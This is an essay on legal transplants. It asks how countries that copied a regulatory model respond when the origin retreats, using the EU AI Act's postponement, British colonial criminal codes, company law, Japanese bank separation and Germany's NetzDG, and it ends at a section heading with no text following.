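# What Happens to Countries That Copied a Regulatory Model When Its Origin Retreats

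## Copied regulation and the ways an origin can retreat

Governments often write regulation by adapting another jurisdiction's law, and that jurisdiction sometimes weakens the original afterwards. The European Union is the current example. Its AI Act of 2024 puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, meaning AI for uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and a year later for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawyers call the AI Omnibus, came into force six days before the first of those dates. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. By then South Korea, Vietnam and the US state of Colorado had passed AI laws that borrow from the EU's approach, and Brazil's Congress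 was considering a similar bill, although the EU had not yet applied the high-risk rules itself.

A legal transplant is a rule that one legal system takes from another. The origin is the jurisdiction that wrote the rule, and a copying country is any country, state or province that adopted all or part of it. The origin retreats when it repeals, postpones, narrows or stops enforcing what others copied.

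### Whether a rule can move at all

Comparative lawyers have argued for fifty years about what a country gets when it copies a law. In *Legal Transplants*, the Scottish legal historian Alan Watson (1974) denied that a society and its laws are usually closely connected. He could draw on centuries of rules passing between very different societies. Watson's explanation, as Teubner (1998) sets it out in *Legal Irritants*, is that lawyers argue from authority and precedent, so they would rather take over a ready rule from abroad than invent one. If Watson is right, local lawyers count a copied rule among their own authorities, and a repeal abroad gives them no particular reason to drop it.

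Otto Kahn-Freund, a labour lawyer who taught in Britain, thought some rules move between countries more easily than others. In *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law*, Kahn-Freund (1974) placed them on a scale from a kidney, which a body may reject, to a carburettor, which works if the mechanic fits it properly. He put shipowners' liability near the carburettor end and thought the hard cases were laws that a government borrows to change its own society. He considered politics the most important factor, and Teubner reports that he denounced Britain's import of American rules on collective labour relations as a misuse of comparative law. Parliament repealed the Industrial Relations Act 1971, which restricted strikes partly on American lines, in 1974 while the American model stayed in force, so a country can drop a copied rule even when the origin has kept it. Kahn-Freund also saw that codes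 can make lawyers resist change. Britain refused to join the Geneva conventions of 1930 and 1931 on cheques and bills of exchange, largely because its lawyers were attached to their successful code of 1882. He concluded that "codified law is tough law", which suggests that a copied rule is harder to remove once a country has worked it into its own code.

Pierre Legrand, a comparatist who attacked Watson in the 1990s, argued that transplants were impossible. The words of a rule can cross a border, but its meaning, in a sentence that Teubner quotes, "does not survive the journey from one legal culture to another". Foljanty (2015) summarises the consequence, which is that foreign law becomes fundamentally different law when lawyers restate it in new surroundings. If so, when the origin repeals its rule, it repeals something the copying country never had. Watson answered that he had always accepted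 that a rule changes in its new home. He said that only rules, institutions and concepts travel, never the "spirit" of a legal system, so he and Legrand were largely using one word in two senses. That seems right, but a narrower question matters more after a retreat, namely how much of the rule's working content still comes from abroad.

Teubner disliked the transplant metaphor because it allows only two outcomes, acceptance or rejection, and he proposed "legal irritant" instead. His example was a 1993 EU directive that brought the continental idea of good faith into British consumer contracts, a year after British judges had called such a duty "unworkable in practice." German courts and professors had built good faith into an elaborate system of doctrine. Teubner expected British judges to work out separate duties instead for landlord and tenant, doctor and patient, and carrier and shipper.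 He expected the imported phrase to change English contract law and to take on a new meaning there.

He also argued that rules transfer more easily when they have only loose contact with the rest of social life, as much law does. Other law works together with an outside process, such as technical standard-setting, and transferring it fails unless that process changes too. The high-risk part of the AI Act works this way, because firms are supposed to show compliance by meeting technical standards that European standards bodies write. A foreign legislature can copy the duty, but it still needs the standards, which were late even in Europe in July 2026.

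The French civil code of 1804 offers a partial check on these positions. Graziadei (2006), in *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions*, recounts that Napoleon's conquests brought the code to the Netherlands, parts of Germany and Poland, and that his fall did not generally lead to its repeal. Where governments did repeal it, they later enacted modified versions. Graziadei attributes this to the code's familiarity from a shared legal heritage, its loose drafting, which made it easy to adapt, and legislators' removal of what they disliked, often the articles on marriage and divorce. Courts later read the same text differently. French judges built a general strict liability for damage by things in a person's care on one unlikely provision, Article 1384, while Italian and Dutch law did not go so far. France never gave up its code, so this history is evidence about the end of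 coercion and only indirectly about an origin's retreat.

### Why countries copy, and what each reason predicts

A country's reason for copying a law ought to affect what happens later. Graziadei identifies force, prestige and the hope of better economic performance as reasons. In 2003 Jonathan Miller, an American law professor, published a more detailed typology, drawn largely from Argentine history. In a cost-saving transplant, drafters adopt a ready-made solution to save time and avoid experimenting. In an externally dictated transplant, a foreign government or lender makes the law a condition of something the country wants. In an entrepreneurial transplant, a local person or group that has invested in the foreign model promotes it and gains from its adoption. In a legitimacy-generating transplant, drafters use the model's prestige to give local law more authority.

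Political scientists who study the spread of policies, among them Beth Simmons, Frank Dobbin and Geoffrey Garrett, use four mechanisms:

- **Coercion:** a powerful state or institution changes the costs and benefits for weaker ones.
- **Competition:** governments match each other to attract investment or protect exports.
- **Learning:** governments update their view of what works from the experience of others.
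- **Emulation:** governments adopt what respected governments treat as proper, with or without evidence that it works.

Coercion corresponds to Miller's externally dictated type and emulation to his legitimacy-generating type. His cost-saving type is close to learning, though a hurried drafter may copy a law without learning anything about its effects. Both lists explain why countries adopt a law, so any conclusions drawn from them about a retreat are inferences.

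A government that copied a rule to save money has no stake in whether the origin still supports it, and should keep it because rewriting it would also cost money. But such a government often keeps saving money after adoption by relying on the origin's guidance and court rulings, which a retreat can cut off. If the government copied the rule because it seemed to work, the origin's reason for retreating matters. Evidence that the rule failed is a reason to follow the origin, while a postponement because standards were late is only a reason for the government to check whether its own standards are ready.

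A law adopted under outside pressure should last about as long as the pressure. Graziadei observes that dominance often disappears along with the force behind it, while prestige does not. A country that adopted a law this way can be expected to follow the origin's retreat quickly, unless the rule has gained local users in the meantime, as the civil code had. Pressure can also reverse, and a country that adopted a rule to satisfy one trading partner may drop it to satisfy another.

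Market access gives a sharper prediction, because the copying country cares about the origin's entry condition and much less about its domestic law. If the EU lightens the duties of its own firms but keeps the same requirements for foreign ones, the copying country still has a strong reason to keep the rule. It loses that reason if the EU relaxes the entry condition too. Competition also pushes countries to follow the origin, since lighter duties cut costs for the origin's firms and rivals elsewhere will ask for the same. Bhayana, in *The EU Omnibus Proposal*, saw a tacit endorsement of a "race to the bottom" in the EU's 2025 move to trim its corporate sustainability laws.

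The effect of a retreat on legitimacy is harder to predict. Graziadei notes that the people who devised a model may know little about its influence abroad, and that local actors manage the process of change. Local supporters can therefore go on defending a model that its origin has abandoned, and Miller's entrepreneurs, who have careers and reputations invested in it, are the likeliest to do so. A model without local supporters is more vulnerable. Graziadei gives the example of a country with no consumer movement that copies strong consumer-protection law from a place that has one. Such a law has few defenders once nobody can cite the origin in its support. A government that copies whatever respected governments do may also copy their simplification just as readily.

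Most copied laws have more than one reason behind them, so I would treat these predictions as clues to look for in a case rather than as forecasts.

### The Brussels effect and the safety floor

Much of the copying in the cases below originates in the EU. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the spread of EU rules beyond the EU the Brussels effect. It can be de jure, when governments enact similar laws, or de facto, when firms apply the EU rule everywhere because one product for all markets is cheaper than several. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) lists Bradford's conditions for the effect. The EU needs a large market, regulatory capacity and a preference for strict standards. Producers must have little ability to take their business elsewhere and find it hard or expensive to separate their EU supply from the rest. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, met these conditions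 well. California and Brazil passed laws that drew on it, and companies such as Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide.

Crum doubts that the AI Act will repeat this, because the risks of AI are less certain than those of earlier digital technologies, the market may turn out less concentrated, and the Act itself is procedural and open-ended. He prefers a rival account, experimentalist governance, in which no jurisdiction sets the rule for all and regulators facing the same uncertain problem watch each other's results and copy selectively. If the EU is the rule-setter, its retreat lowers the standard for everyone who took it from Brussels, whereas under experimentalist governance its postponement is one more result for other regulators to study. Some of them will reasonably decide to go ahead.

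Evidence on the de facto form is mixed. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026) gives its main finding that, among the companies that cite the AI Act in their governance disclosures, nearly half have no legal obligation to follow it. A mention in a disclosure is weaker evidence than a changed product, however. The Brussels Times also notes that some US firms have responded to EU digital rules with Europe-only versions of their services, as one would expect where separating the markets is cheap.

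The safety floor is the minimum protection that holds everywhere, either because laws require it or because firms apply one standard worldwide. A retreat can lower it in both cases. Countries that copied the rules may weaken their laws, which takes time and a vote. Firms that had applied the EU standard voluntarily can stop much sooner, and people in a country that never had such a law would then lose protection even though its own laws had not changed.

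### Four kinds of retreat

Repeal is the simplest kind of retreat. It removes the rule and ends the supply of new guidance and court rulings that a foreign regulator could consult.

When a rule is delayed, it remains law but takes effect later. The European Union said it postponed the high-risk duties because standards, guidance and the appointment of national authorities were late. A copying country's own date can then arrive first, so its regulator has to interpret the duty without any European practice to consult.

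Narrowing keeps a rule in force but applies it to fewer people or makes it require less. The AI Omnibus does both. It redefines "safety component", a term that helps decide which AI systems count as high-risk, to exclude functions such as user assistance or convenience. It also softens the duty on AI literacy, so that firms must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient. Bhayana describes a blunter method in the EU's supply-chain law, where the Council proposed to cover only companies with at least 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. Governments seldom call any of this a retreat. The EU presents its AI changes as clarification and simplification that leave the level of protection intact, and the same regulation adds a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. For a copying country, it matters whether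 the particular duty it copied became lighter.

Under non-enforcement, the law's text stays the same, but a regulator stops opening cases or a government leaves the regulator without the staff to pursue them. This form of retreat is the hardest to see from abroad, and it gives other legislatures no amendment to copy.

### What ties a copy to its origin

The same retreat can leave one copying country untouched and another in difficulty, depending on the link between the two laws.

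| Link | How it works | Effect of a retreat |
|---|---|---|
| None | Legislators borrowed the text and nothing else | No legal effect |
| Conditional market access | The origin opens its market to those who meet its standard | Depends on whether the entry condition changes too |
| Reference written into the law | The copying country's statute names the origin's rule | None if the reference has a fixed date; automatic change if it tracks the current text |
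| Shared technical standards | Firms in both places rely on the same standards to show compliance | The copied duty may apply before the standards exist |
| Accession duties | A country must adopt the origin's law to join it or remain a member | The country normally has to adopt the change as well |

The main example of conditional market access is the adequacy decision, an EU finding that a country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there without extra safeguards. Graziadei describes an old example of references with a fixed date, the "reception statutes" that many American states passed after independence. These took over English common law and Acts of Parliament as they stood on a set date, such as 1776, so later changes in England had no automatic effect. In the EU, a firm that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law behind it. Accession binds a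 country most tightly. Kahn-Freund described how, when Britain joined the European Communities, European competition rules automatically became part of English law and Parliament rewrote parts of company law to match.

### Stranded, keep and follow

A copying country keeps a rule when it leaves the rule in force after the origin has dropped or weakened its own. It follows the origin when it weakens its rule because the origin did. It is stranded when its rule depends on something the origin no longer supplies, such as standards, guidance, court rulings or market access. A country can keep a rule and be stranded with it, because keeping and following are choices, while being stranded is a situation.

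A rule kept on paper may have little effect. Graziadei reports that the World Bank had supported 330 rule-of-law projects since 1990, at a cost of almost $3 billion, and that it is often impossible to say without qualification whether transplanted law works as intended or is a façade. The same doubt applies to a copied rule that survives its origin's retreat, and the way to test it is to look at enforcement.

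Following is the hardest outcome to establish, because it is a claim about cause. Four kinds of evidence bear on it.

To count as following the origin, a copying country has to move after the first public sign of retreat, not necessarily after the final vote. The European Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, eight months before it took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Crum wrote in August 2025 that the Commission was considering a pause. A government that softened its AI bill in early 2026 could therefore have been following the EU.

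**Resemblance of content.** *Legal Transplants and Economics* (Edwards, 2007) raises the possibility that countries with similar political and social conditions arrive at similar laws independently. They could arrive at similar cuts the same way, so it is weak evidence of copying when two governments both lighten the burden on small firms. A shared arbitrary detail, such as the same new starting date or turnover threshold, is much better evidence.

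An explanatory memorandum, committee report or ministerial speech that cites the origin's change is the most direct evidence available that a country is copying it. Even this is open to doubt, since a minister who had already decided to weaken a rule may cite the EU as a convenient example. The absence of a citation proves little either, because governments do not always like to admit that they are copying.

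**A common cause.** Industry or the US government may have pressed both jurisdictions at once, in which case the copying country might have moved anyway. According to Crum, American pushback against EU digital rules and similar signals from European companies led the Commission to consider a pause. The lobbying has continued. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, urges Europe to simplify its rules and work more closely with the United States. The same people could make the same case in Seoul or Brasília. A common cause would be more likely if the pressure on the copying country began before the origin moved, or if that country also cut provisions that the origin left alone. If countries that never copied the EU weakened their AI rules in the same months and under the same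 lobbying, the EU's retreat explains little.

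## Older copied laws after the origin changed

Countries that copied the EU's AI Act have had about a year to react to the EU's retreat from it, which is too short to tell a deliberate decision from legislative delay. Other copied laws are decades old, and some are more than a century old. Researchers have counted what happened to copied company laws and to the criminal laws Britain left in its colonies. Japan's copy of an American banking rule has been studied less, but the sequence of dates is clear. Few of these researchers set out to study retreats, so their numbers are only indirect evidence of what happens after one.

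### Company law

Pistor, Keinan and colleagues (2002), in *The evolution of corporate law*, compared roughly 200 years of legal change in ten jurisdictions, including both origin and copying countries, from the English common law, French civil law and German civil law families. Company law in the origin countries changed substantially, most of all in the rules on corporate finance. Copying countries often kept the adopted text for decades, although their economies had changed a great deal. Pistor, Keinan and colleagues (2003), in *Evolution of Corporate Law and the Transplant Effect*, drew on six countries and reported that, in every legal family, copied law often stagnates for long periods and that change, when it comes, tends to be "radical, if not erratic". Some copying countries had begun comprehensive reforms under pressure from globalisation, but the team thought it too early to say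 whether their law had started to develop on its own.

Lawyers in copying countries go on reading the origin's law, according to Holger Spamann, a Harvard legal scholar. His *Contemporary Legal Transplants* (2009) examined company-law textbooks and the drafting histories of company and securities statutes in 32 countries outside the legal core of Western Europe and North America. It covered nine common-law countries, seven civil-law countries and OHADA, an organisation that makes uniform business law for francophone Africa. Spamann looked for citations of foreign law, foreign-trained authors and drafters, and passages copied word for word. In Kenya the only cases cited were English. Francophone Africa relied on French materials, Latin America drew on several sources, and civil-law materials did not seem to reach the common-law countries. The leading American, French and German textbooks,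 by contrast, contained no references to foreign law. Spamann suggests that foreign law probably spreads through channels such as legal aid programmes, trade and study at foreign universities, which mostly connect countries of the same legal family.

Pistor's team also found that external models remain dominant years after a country copies a law. A country may leave its statute alone for thirty years and still turn to the old origin when it rewrites it. Changes at the origin would then reach the country late and all at once.

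Spamann is careful about how much citations prove. He did not measure how much text the statutes share, because the 1% of a statute that is not copied can reverse the effect of the other 99%. His survey also ended in 2006 and left out East Asia and the formerly socialist countries, where influences are more mixed. Cabrelli and Siems (2015), in *Convergence, Legal Origins, and Transplants in Comparative Corporate Law*, asked national experts to solve ten hypothetical company-law disputes under the law of ten countries. They found some evidence of transplants but concluded that legal origins have only limited value in explaining today's company law. However, they studied eight European countries, the United States and Japan, while Spamann restricted his argument to the periphery, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to.

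Copying countries also differ from one another. Siems (2007), in *Shareholder Protection Around the World*, attributes much of the variation to which version of a law each country copied and whether its lawmakers kept following changes in the origin's law. He scored the law of 20 countries for every year from 1995 to 2005 on ten variables, such as whether anyone who buys 30% of a listed company must offer to buy the rest. In his account, most of Latin America copied an old European law and then hardly changed it. China copied a newer version much later and scored better. Malaysia, Canada, Austria and Luxembourg kept following the countries they had copied. Japan overtook both its models, having copied German law about a century earlier and American law about fifty years earlier.

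Siems gives several reasons why a country might keep an older copied law after the origin changes its own. Its legislature and courts may be slow to adapt any law. Its lawyers may not read the origin's language and so may miss the changes. Or the country may not need the new rule, since a law on public takeovers matters little where hardly any companies have dispersed shareholders.

His evidence is thinner for the long run than for the decade he measured. His 150-year curves are simplified sketches, and some examples fit them loosely. Canada, which is supposed to follow Britain without overtaking it, scored higher than Britain in 1995. He also coded the rules as written, and he warns that China's higher score does not mean that Swiss shareholders are in more danger than Chinese ones. Still, the version a country copied matters after a retreat, because a country that copied before the cut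 keeps the stricter text until it acts, while one that copies afterwards starts from the lighter text.

A larger difficulty in using any of this research to predict what follows a retreat is that the changes copying countries ignored were mostly additions. Siems describes shareholder protection in Britain, France and Germany as improving constantly over two centuries. A country that leaves its copied law unchanged while the origin adds rules ends up with the weaker law, but if the origin cuts its rules, the same inaction leaves the copying country with the stricter one.

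British company law contains one clear retreat. From 1929 Britain banned companies from financing the purchase of their own shares, for instance by lending the buyer the money, and many Commonwealth countries and colonies copied the ban. Britain lifted it for private companies in October 2008. Singapore did the same in July 2015, probably following Britain, since it drew the same line between private and public companies. Hong Kong considered the same question but kept the ban for private companies too, with easier exemptions, in a rewritten companies ordinance that took effect in 2014. Company lawyers in both cities routinely read English law, so ignorance of the British change cannot explain the difference.

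### British criminal law in the former colonies

In 1967 England and Wales stopped punishing sex between two men in private if both were at least 21. Scotland made a similar change in 1980 and Northern Ireland in 1982. By 1967 many colonies had already become independent, with criminal codes Britain had left them.

In *British Colonialism and the Criminalization of Homosexuality*, Han and O'Mahoney compared the laws of 185 countries as they stood in the summer of 2010. Of the countries that still criminalised homosexual conduct, 57% had a legal system of British origin. Almost 70% of the countries with a British legal origin still criminalised it, compared with about 24% of other countries. The gap widened when they controlled for religion, wealth, inequality, democracy and human rights treaties. For a country with average values on all of these, the estimated probability of having such a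 law was 4% without a British legal origin and almost 80% with one. On a narrower list of overseas colonies, 30 had such a law, and 27 of those had been British.

They argue that the colonies received the law while Britain still had it, and became independent before Britain's later change could be extended to them. After independence, no mechanism carried British amendments over, so the law stayed unless a strong domestic group favoured repeal.

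Han and O'Mahoney also tested the stronger claim that British rule had "poisoned" the prospects of repeal. The mean time from independence to decriminalisation was about 75 years for British colonies, 94 for Spanish ones and 29 for French ones. Counted from 1945, it was 48 years for British colonies and 47 for Spanish ones. They concluded that the evidence did not show British colonies were slower to decriminalise.

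This conclusion is weaker than the first one. Han and O'Mahoney write in their main text that they left out countries that had not yet repealed their laws, but in a footnote that they gave those countries an end date of 2010. The first method omits the countries that have kept their laws longest, and the second understates how long they kept them. More of those countries are former British colonies than any other kind. The mean of 75 years also cannot describe British Africa or most of British Asia, where independence came after 1946. Old settler states such as the United States, where the Supreme Court struck down the last state sodomy laws in 2003, must raise the mean considerably, though Han and O'Mahoney report that leaving them out does not substantially change their estimates. Our World in Data (2026) now publishes decriminalisation dates up to 2025, which would allow a better test.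 The data also cover only the law on paper, which many governments seldom or never enforce.

French colonies, by contrast, generally did not inherit a sodomy law, because France had dropped its own in 1791. But Algeria (1966), Cameroon (1972) and Mauritania (1984) passed their own after independence.

The number of countries that criminalise same-sex acts has fallen since Han and O'Mahoney wrote. They cite a 2011 count of 76 by ILGA, an international federation of gay and lesbian organisations. ILGA World's *Pride Month* update gives the current figure as 65 United Nations member states, after the first rise in almost a decade. According to GCN's *Number of countries criminalising same-sex acts grew for first time*, Burkina Faso, a former French colony, criminalised homosexuality for the first time in 2025, and Trinidad and Tobago reversed its decriminalisation.

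#### How repeal came

Canada is the country most likely to have followed England. Its government introduced a reform bill in December 1967, five months after the English Act, and Parliament passed it in 1969. The law exempted acts in private between two people who were both at least 21. These conditions are close to the English ones, and Canada would have been unlikely to arrive at the same arbitrary age limit by chance.

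Most former colonies that repealed these laws did so much later and for other reasons. New Zealand's parliament acted in 1986 and Hong Kong's legislature in 1991, while Hong Kong was still British. Britain still governed five Caribbean territories, so it could impose its change of policy there, and it repealed their laws by executive order at the start of 2001.

Elsewhere, courts have brought about much of the decriminalisation, usually by applying their own country's constitution. The Delhi High Court ruled against criminalisation on 2 July 2009. India's Supreme Court overturned that ruling in 2013, then decriminalised consensual sex between adults in September 2018. Courts in Belize and Botswana struck down similar laws in 2016 and 2019. MambaOnline's *Global LGBTI Equality* lists Singapore, Mauritius, Dominica and the Cook Islands as having decriminalised since the beginning of 2023. Parliaments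 changed the law in Singapore and the Cook Islands, and courts did so in Mauritius and Dominica. The Mauritian court counted the law's colonial origin against it, reasoning that the law had never expressed Mauritian values.

The outcome was the opposite in Trinidad and Tobago because of a different colonial inheritance, a savings clause in its constitution that protects laws from before independence against rights-based challenges. A judge struck down the country's law in 2018, but the Court of Appeal relied on the clause to restore it in March 2025. Several Caribbean constitutions have such clauses, which can prevent courts from striking down a copied law however long ago the country of origin gave it up.

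#### A law written for India

Britain is an unusual origin for these laws because its own law never contained the most widely copied wording. Section 377 of the Indian Penal Code of 1860 punished "carnal intercourse against the order of nature" with up to life imprisonment. British officials wrote the code for India, partly to protect Christians from "corruption" and to correct local custom, according to Han and O'Mahoney. English law punished "buggery" under separate statutes, so when Parliament changed those statutes in 1967, it produced no amendment to section 377 that a legislature in Asia or Africa could have copied.

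The code then spread from India. Colonial magistrates, often inexperienced laymen without legal resources, saved effort by copying existing codes, chiefly the Indian code and Queensland's code of 1899. They did not answer to the people these laws governed.

If India is the real origin, it retreated in 2018, and in July 2024 it replaced its entire penal code with one that has no equivalent of section 377. Pakistan, Bangladesh and Myanmar still have the section, and Sri Lanka's penal code has the same offence as section 365. Singapore inherited section 377 from the Indian code, and in 1938 its colonial government added section 377A, on "gross indecency" between men, from an English statute of 1885. Singapore's parliament repealed section 377 in 2007 but deliberately kept 377A, forty years after England had largely decriminalised the same conduct. It repealed 377A in 2022, with effect from January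 2023.

### Bank separation in the United States and Japan

The United States separated banking from securities business in 1933, after thousands of bank failures. The Glass-Steagall Act barred banks from underwriting most securities, which means buying new issues to resell to investors. It also barred banks from affiliating with firms engaged principally in that business. Japan adopted a similar separation in Article 65 of its Securities and Exchange Law of 1948, while under American occupation. Japanese banks had dominated underwriting before the war.

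Spamann notes that the occupation authorities also rewrote Japan's company law on the model of a 1933 Illinois statute, only because the American officials involved happened to be Illinois attorneys. When the occupation ended in 1952, Japan abolished its American-style securities commission but kept Article 65, which it had adopted under pressure from the occupation. The most likely reason is that Japanese securities firms supported the article, which reserved a lucrative business for them.

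Both countries loosened the separation in stages, and the order of events matters for deciding whether Japan followed.

| Period | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–1989 | The Federal Reserve lets affiliates of banks underwrite restricted securities, up to 5% and then 10% of their revenue | No general change |
| 1992–1993 | No major change | Parliament lets banks own securities subsidiaries, which start without the right to deal in shares |
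| 1996–1997 | The Federal Reserve raises the limit to 25% | The government announces its "Big Bang" reforms, then opens all business except shares to the subsidiaries |
| 1998–1999 | Congress repeals the ban on affiliation in November 1999 | A law of June 1998 leads to the removal of the last limits on the subsidiaries in 1999 |

The Japanese law of 1992 amended 16 financial statutes. American Banker's *Japan Parliament votes to breach wall between banks, brokerages* reported at the time that banks would initially be allowed into the securities industry only through subsidiaries. Securities firms fought the reform, and *Japan: Separation of Banking and Securities Business and Conflicts of Interest*, a journal article, attributes their opposition more to fear of losing business than to concern for investors. When subsidiaries opened in 1993, Japan added a "firewall" that restricted the sharing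 of client information between a bank and its securities arm.

The later steps were part of a wider programme, the Big Bang. Prime Minister Ryutaro Hashimoto announced it in November 1996 to solve Japan's bad debt problem and bring its financial markets level with New York and London by 2001 (Osaki 2005). The Financial System Reform Law of June 1998 amended 24 statutes and took effect that December. According to a timeline in *Financial Crises in Japan and Latin America*, the subsidiaries were allowed into all business except equities in 1997, and the remaining limits ended in 1999.

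The timing allows for Japan having followed the United States if the first sign of American retreat was the Federal Reserve's orders of 1987 and 1989. It does not fit the repeal itself, because Japan passed its own law 17 months before Congress voted, although repeal bills had been before Congress for years. Both countries let banks in through separate companies, but the Federal Reserve capped the share of those companies' revenue that could come from underwriting, while Japan excluded a type of business. Japan would probably have adopted the cap if it had been copying the American reform.

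Hashimoto's stated aim for the Big Bang was to make Tokyo competitive with New York and London, and Britain had never had a Glass-Steagall Act. Banks in both Japan and the United States wanted the securities business, and both governments worried about losing it to other financial centres. Competition and these shared pressures explain the loosening of the 1990s better than imitation does, though the American precedent surely made the case for it easier to argue.

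Explicit talk of imitation came afterwards. In the early or mid-2000s Global Custodian, a trade magazine, relayed reports in Tokyo that the authorities were considering whether to "follow the American example" and let a single institution do banking, broking and insurance. A spokesman for one of the largest banks thought the change likely within a couple of years but could not confirm the plan's contents. Japan did not go that far. The Financial Instruments and Exchange Act, which replaced the 1948 law in 2007, still bars banks from most securities business in their own name, with exceptions such as government bonds and investment funds.

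This is close to American law, because the 1999 repeal was only partial. Congress removed the ban on affiliation but kept the provisions that stop banks from underwriting most securities themselves. In both countries, a bank and a securities firm can now belong to the same group but must remain separate companies.

Japan kept a stricter firewall than the United States. The Federal Reserve had attached similar conditions to its early permissions and dropped most of them in 1997. Japan eased its firewall for corporate clients in 2009 and again for listed companies in 2022, but has not abolished it. IBA Japan (2021), a bankers' lobby, called the restriction a major constraint on financial groups and pointed out that Japan had modelled its regime on a law that the United States abolished in 1999. By 2021, the banks had won only part of what they wanted.

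### What the older copies predict

When a country retreats from a regulatory model, the countries that copied it will most likely do nothing for a long time. Most copied company laws stayed the same while the original changed, and section 377 remained in force in much of Asia and Africa after both Britain and India had reformed their laws. A rule's survival is weak evidence that anyone still supports it, since it may remain only because nobody has taken up its repeal.

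When a country eventually reforms a law it copied, its drafters tend to consult the origin's current law. A cut to the original law can therefore be copied years later as part of a larger overhaul, as Britain's change on share purchases was in Singapore. Countries whose lawyers follow the origin closely will reform sooner, and following it has become easier. A Latin American legislature might once have missed a reform of French company law, but the EU publishes its laws in English, and law firms around the world report its amendments within days. Countries should now keep outdated laws out of ignorance less often than they did in Siems's long-run examples, though slow legislatures should delay reform about as often.

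In several of these cases, local interests affected the copied law's fate more than the origin did. Japanese securities firms defended Article 65 for four decades after the occupation, and banks gradually weakened it. In many former colonies, the people whom section 377 threatened could not safely organise against it, and keeping it cost no industry money. Business regulations have opponents with money and lawyers from the day they pass, so a copied one should come under attack much sooner after a retreat than a copied criminal code did.

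Colonial law is a weak guide to what countries will do with rules they chose, partly because no elected legislature in Nairobi or Rangoon weighed the Indian code against the alternatives, so later parliaments had no original judgement to revisit when Britain changed its own law. Countries also received these codes whole, with hundreds of offences, and replacing one section may have seemed hardly worth the political trouble.

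Choice also affects how well a copied law works. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, found in data from 49 countries that the way a country first received foreign law mattered more for the effectiveness of its legal institutions than which legal family the law came from. Countries did better if they adapted the law or already knew its basic principles. This evidence concerns effectiveness rather than survival, so it doesn't settle whether such laws last longer after the origin retreats. A country has more reason to keep a law it adapted to its own needs, but a legislature that chose a rule freely will also find it easier to change it.

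The colonial codes also needed very little from abroad once they were in force. A Kenyan magistrate could apply the penal code after independence in 1963 without help from London, but a regulator that has copied the EU's high-risk rules may still depend on European technical standards.

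## Germany's online hate-speech law and its copies abroad

Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, known as NetzDG, required large social networks to deal quickly with complaints about illegal posts. Members of Russia's parliament imitated it within two weeks. Unlike the colonies on which Britain imposed its criminal codes, the countries that imitated NetzDG did so by choice. Germany repealed most of the act in May 2024, after a new EU law had replaced it. By then several governments had used NetzDG to justify laws of their own, and some of those laws are still in force.

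### What NetzDG required

The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Verbesserung der Rechtsdurchsetzung in sozialen Netzwerken* (2017) put its main duties on profit-making social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. It defined illegal content by listing about twenty offences already in the criminal code, including incitement to hatred, insult, defamation and the display of banned symbols, and it created no new speech crimes.

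Each network had to offer a complaint procedure that users could easily find and reach. After a complaint, it had 24 hours to remove or block "manifestly" unlawful content. It had to act on other unlawful content without delay, usually within seven days. It could take longer if the decision depended on whether a factual claim was true, or if it passed the case to a recognised self-regulation body and accepted that body's decision. It then had to explain the decision to both the complainant and the user who had posted the content, and keep removed content for ten weeks as evidence. A network that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report every six months on how it had handled them.

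The act set a maximum fine of €5 million, or €50 million for companies through a cross-reference to Germany's general law on administrative offences. The offence was failing to run a proper procedure, so a network did not break the law merely by misjudging one post. Before fining a network over posts it had left up, the Federal Office of Justice normally had to ask a court whether the posts were illegal, and the court's answer was binding.

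### Counting the copies

Justitia, a Danish think tank that campaigns for free speech, twice counted the countries with laws or bills resembling NetzDG. Mchangama and Fiss (2019), in *The Digital Berlin Wall*, found such laws or bills in 13 countries and the EU. Mchangama and Alkiviadou (2020), in a sequel of the same name, added Egypt and 11 other countries, bringing the total to 25. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, classed only four of the 25 as free.

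A law or bill qualified if it made platforms answerable for their users' content in a way "broadly similar" to NetzDG. For the first 13 countries, Mchangama and Fiss recorded the removal deadline, what triggered the duty to remove content, who could order removal, whether the measure was in force and whether anyone had mentioned NetzDG when proposing or debating it, though a mention was not required for inclusion. Officials or legislators had cited NetzDG in nine of these countries and in four of the 11 added in 2020, so 13 of the 25 have an explicit reference. Mchangama and Alkiviadou also counted an indirect link for Nigeria and Cambodia, because their drafters had looked at Singapore's law and Singapore's government had cited NetzDG in a green paper. The remaining ten are on the list because their measures look similar.

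Some of the copies do not look very similar to NetzDG. Kenya's guidelines took effect in July 2017, before NetzDG did, and Cambodia had been working on its cybercrime law since 2010. Ethiopia's law set no penalty for platforms. Several entries were only bills, and Mchangama and Fiss marked seven of the first 13 countries as having a measure in force.

Even an explicit citation of NetzDG can mislead. A Malaysian minister defended an act against fake news by saying that Germany had its own "anti-fake news law", although NetzDG did not make false news illegal as such. A senior Venezuelan politician defended a law with prison terms of 10 to 20 years by describing NetzDG as a duty to delete messages that users reported as offensive. Comparative lawyers disagree about whether a rule keeps its meaning when another country copies its wording, but Malaysia and Venezuela did not copy even the wording.

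The evidence of copying is stronger for Brazil. The bill its Senate approved in 2020 covered platforms with more than two million users in the country, the same arbitrary threshold as in NetzDG, and one senator said the draft was clearly inspired by the German law. But the bill left out NetzDG's central requirement that companies delete posts.

The counts therefore show that many governments found Germany's example useful, and roughly how many said so, but not how many would have acted without it. Mchangama and Fiss accept that several of these countries already had draconian rules and could have tightened them anyway. Testing Germany's influence would require comparing these results with the years before 2017, or with similar governments that never mentioned Germany, and neither count does this.

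### Why Germany gave up the law

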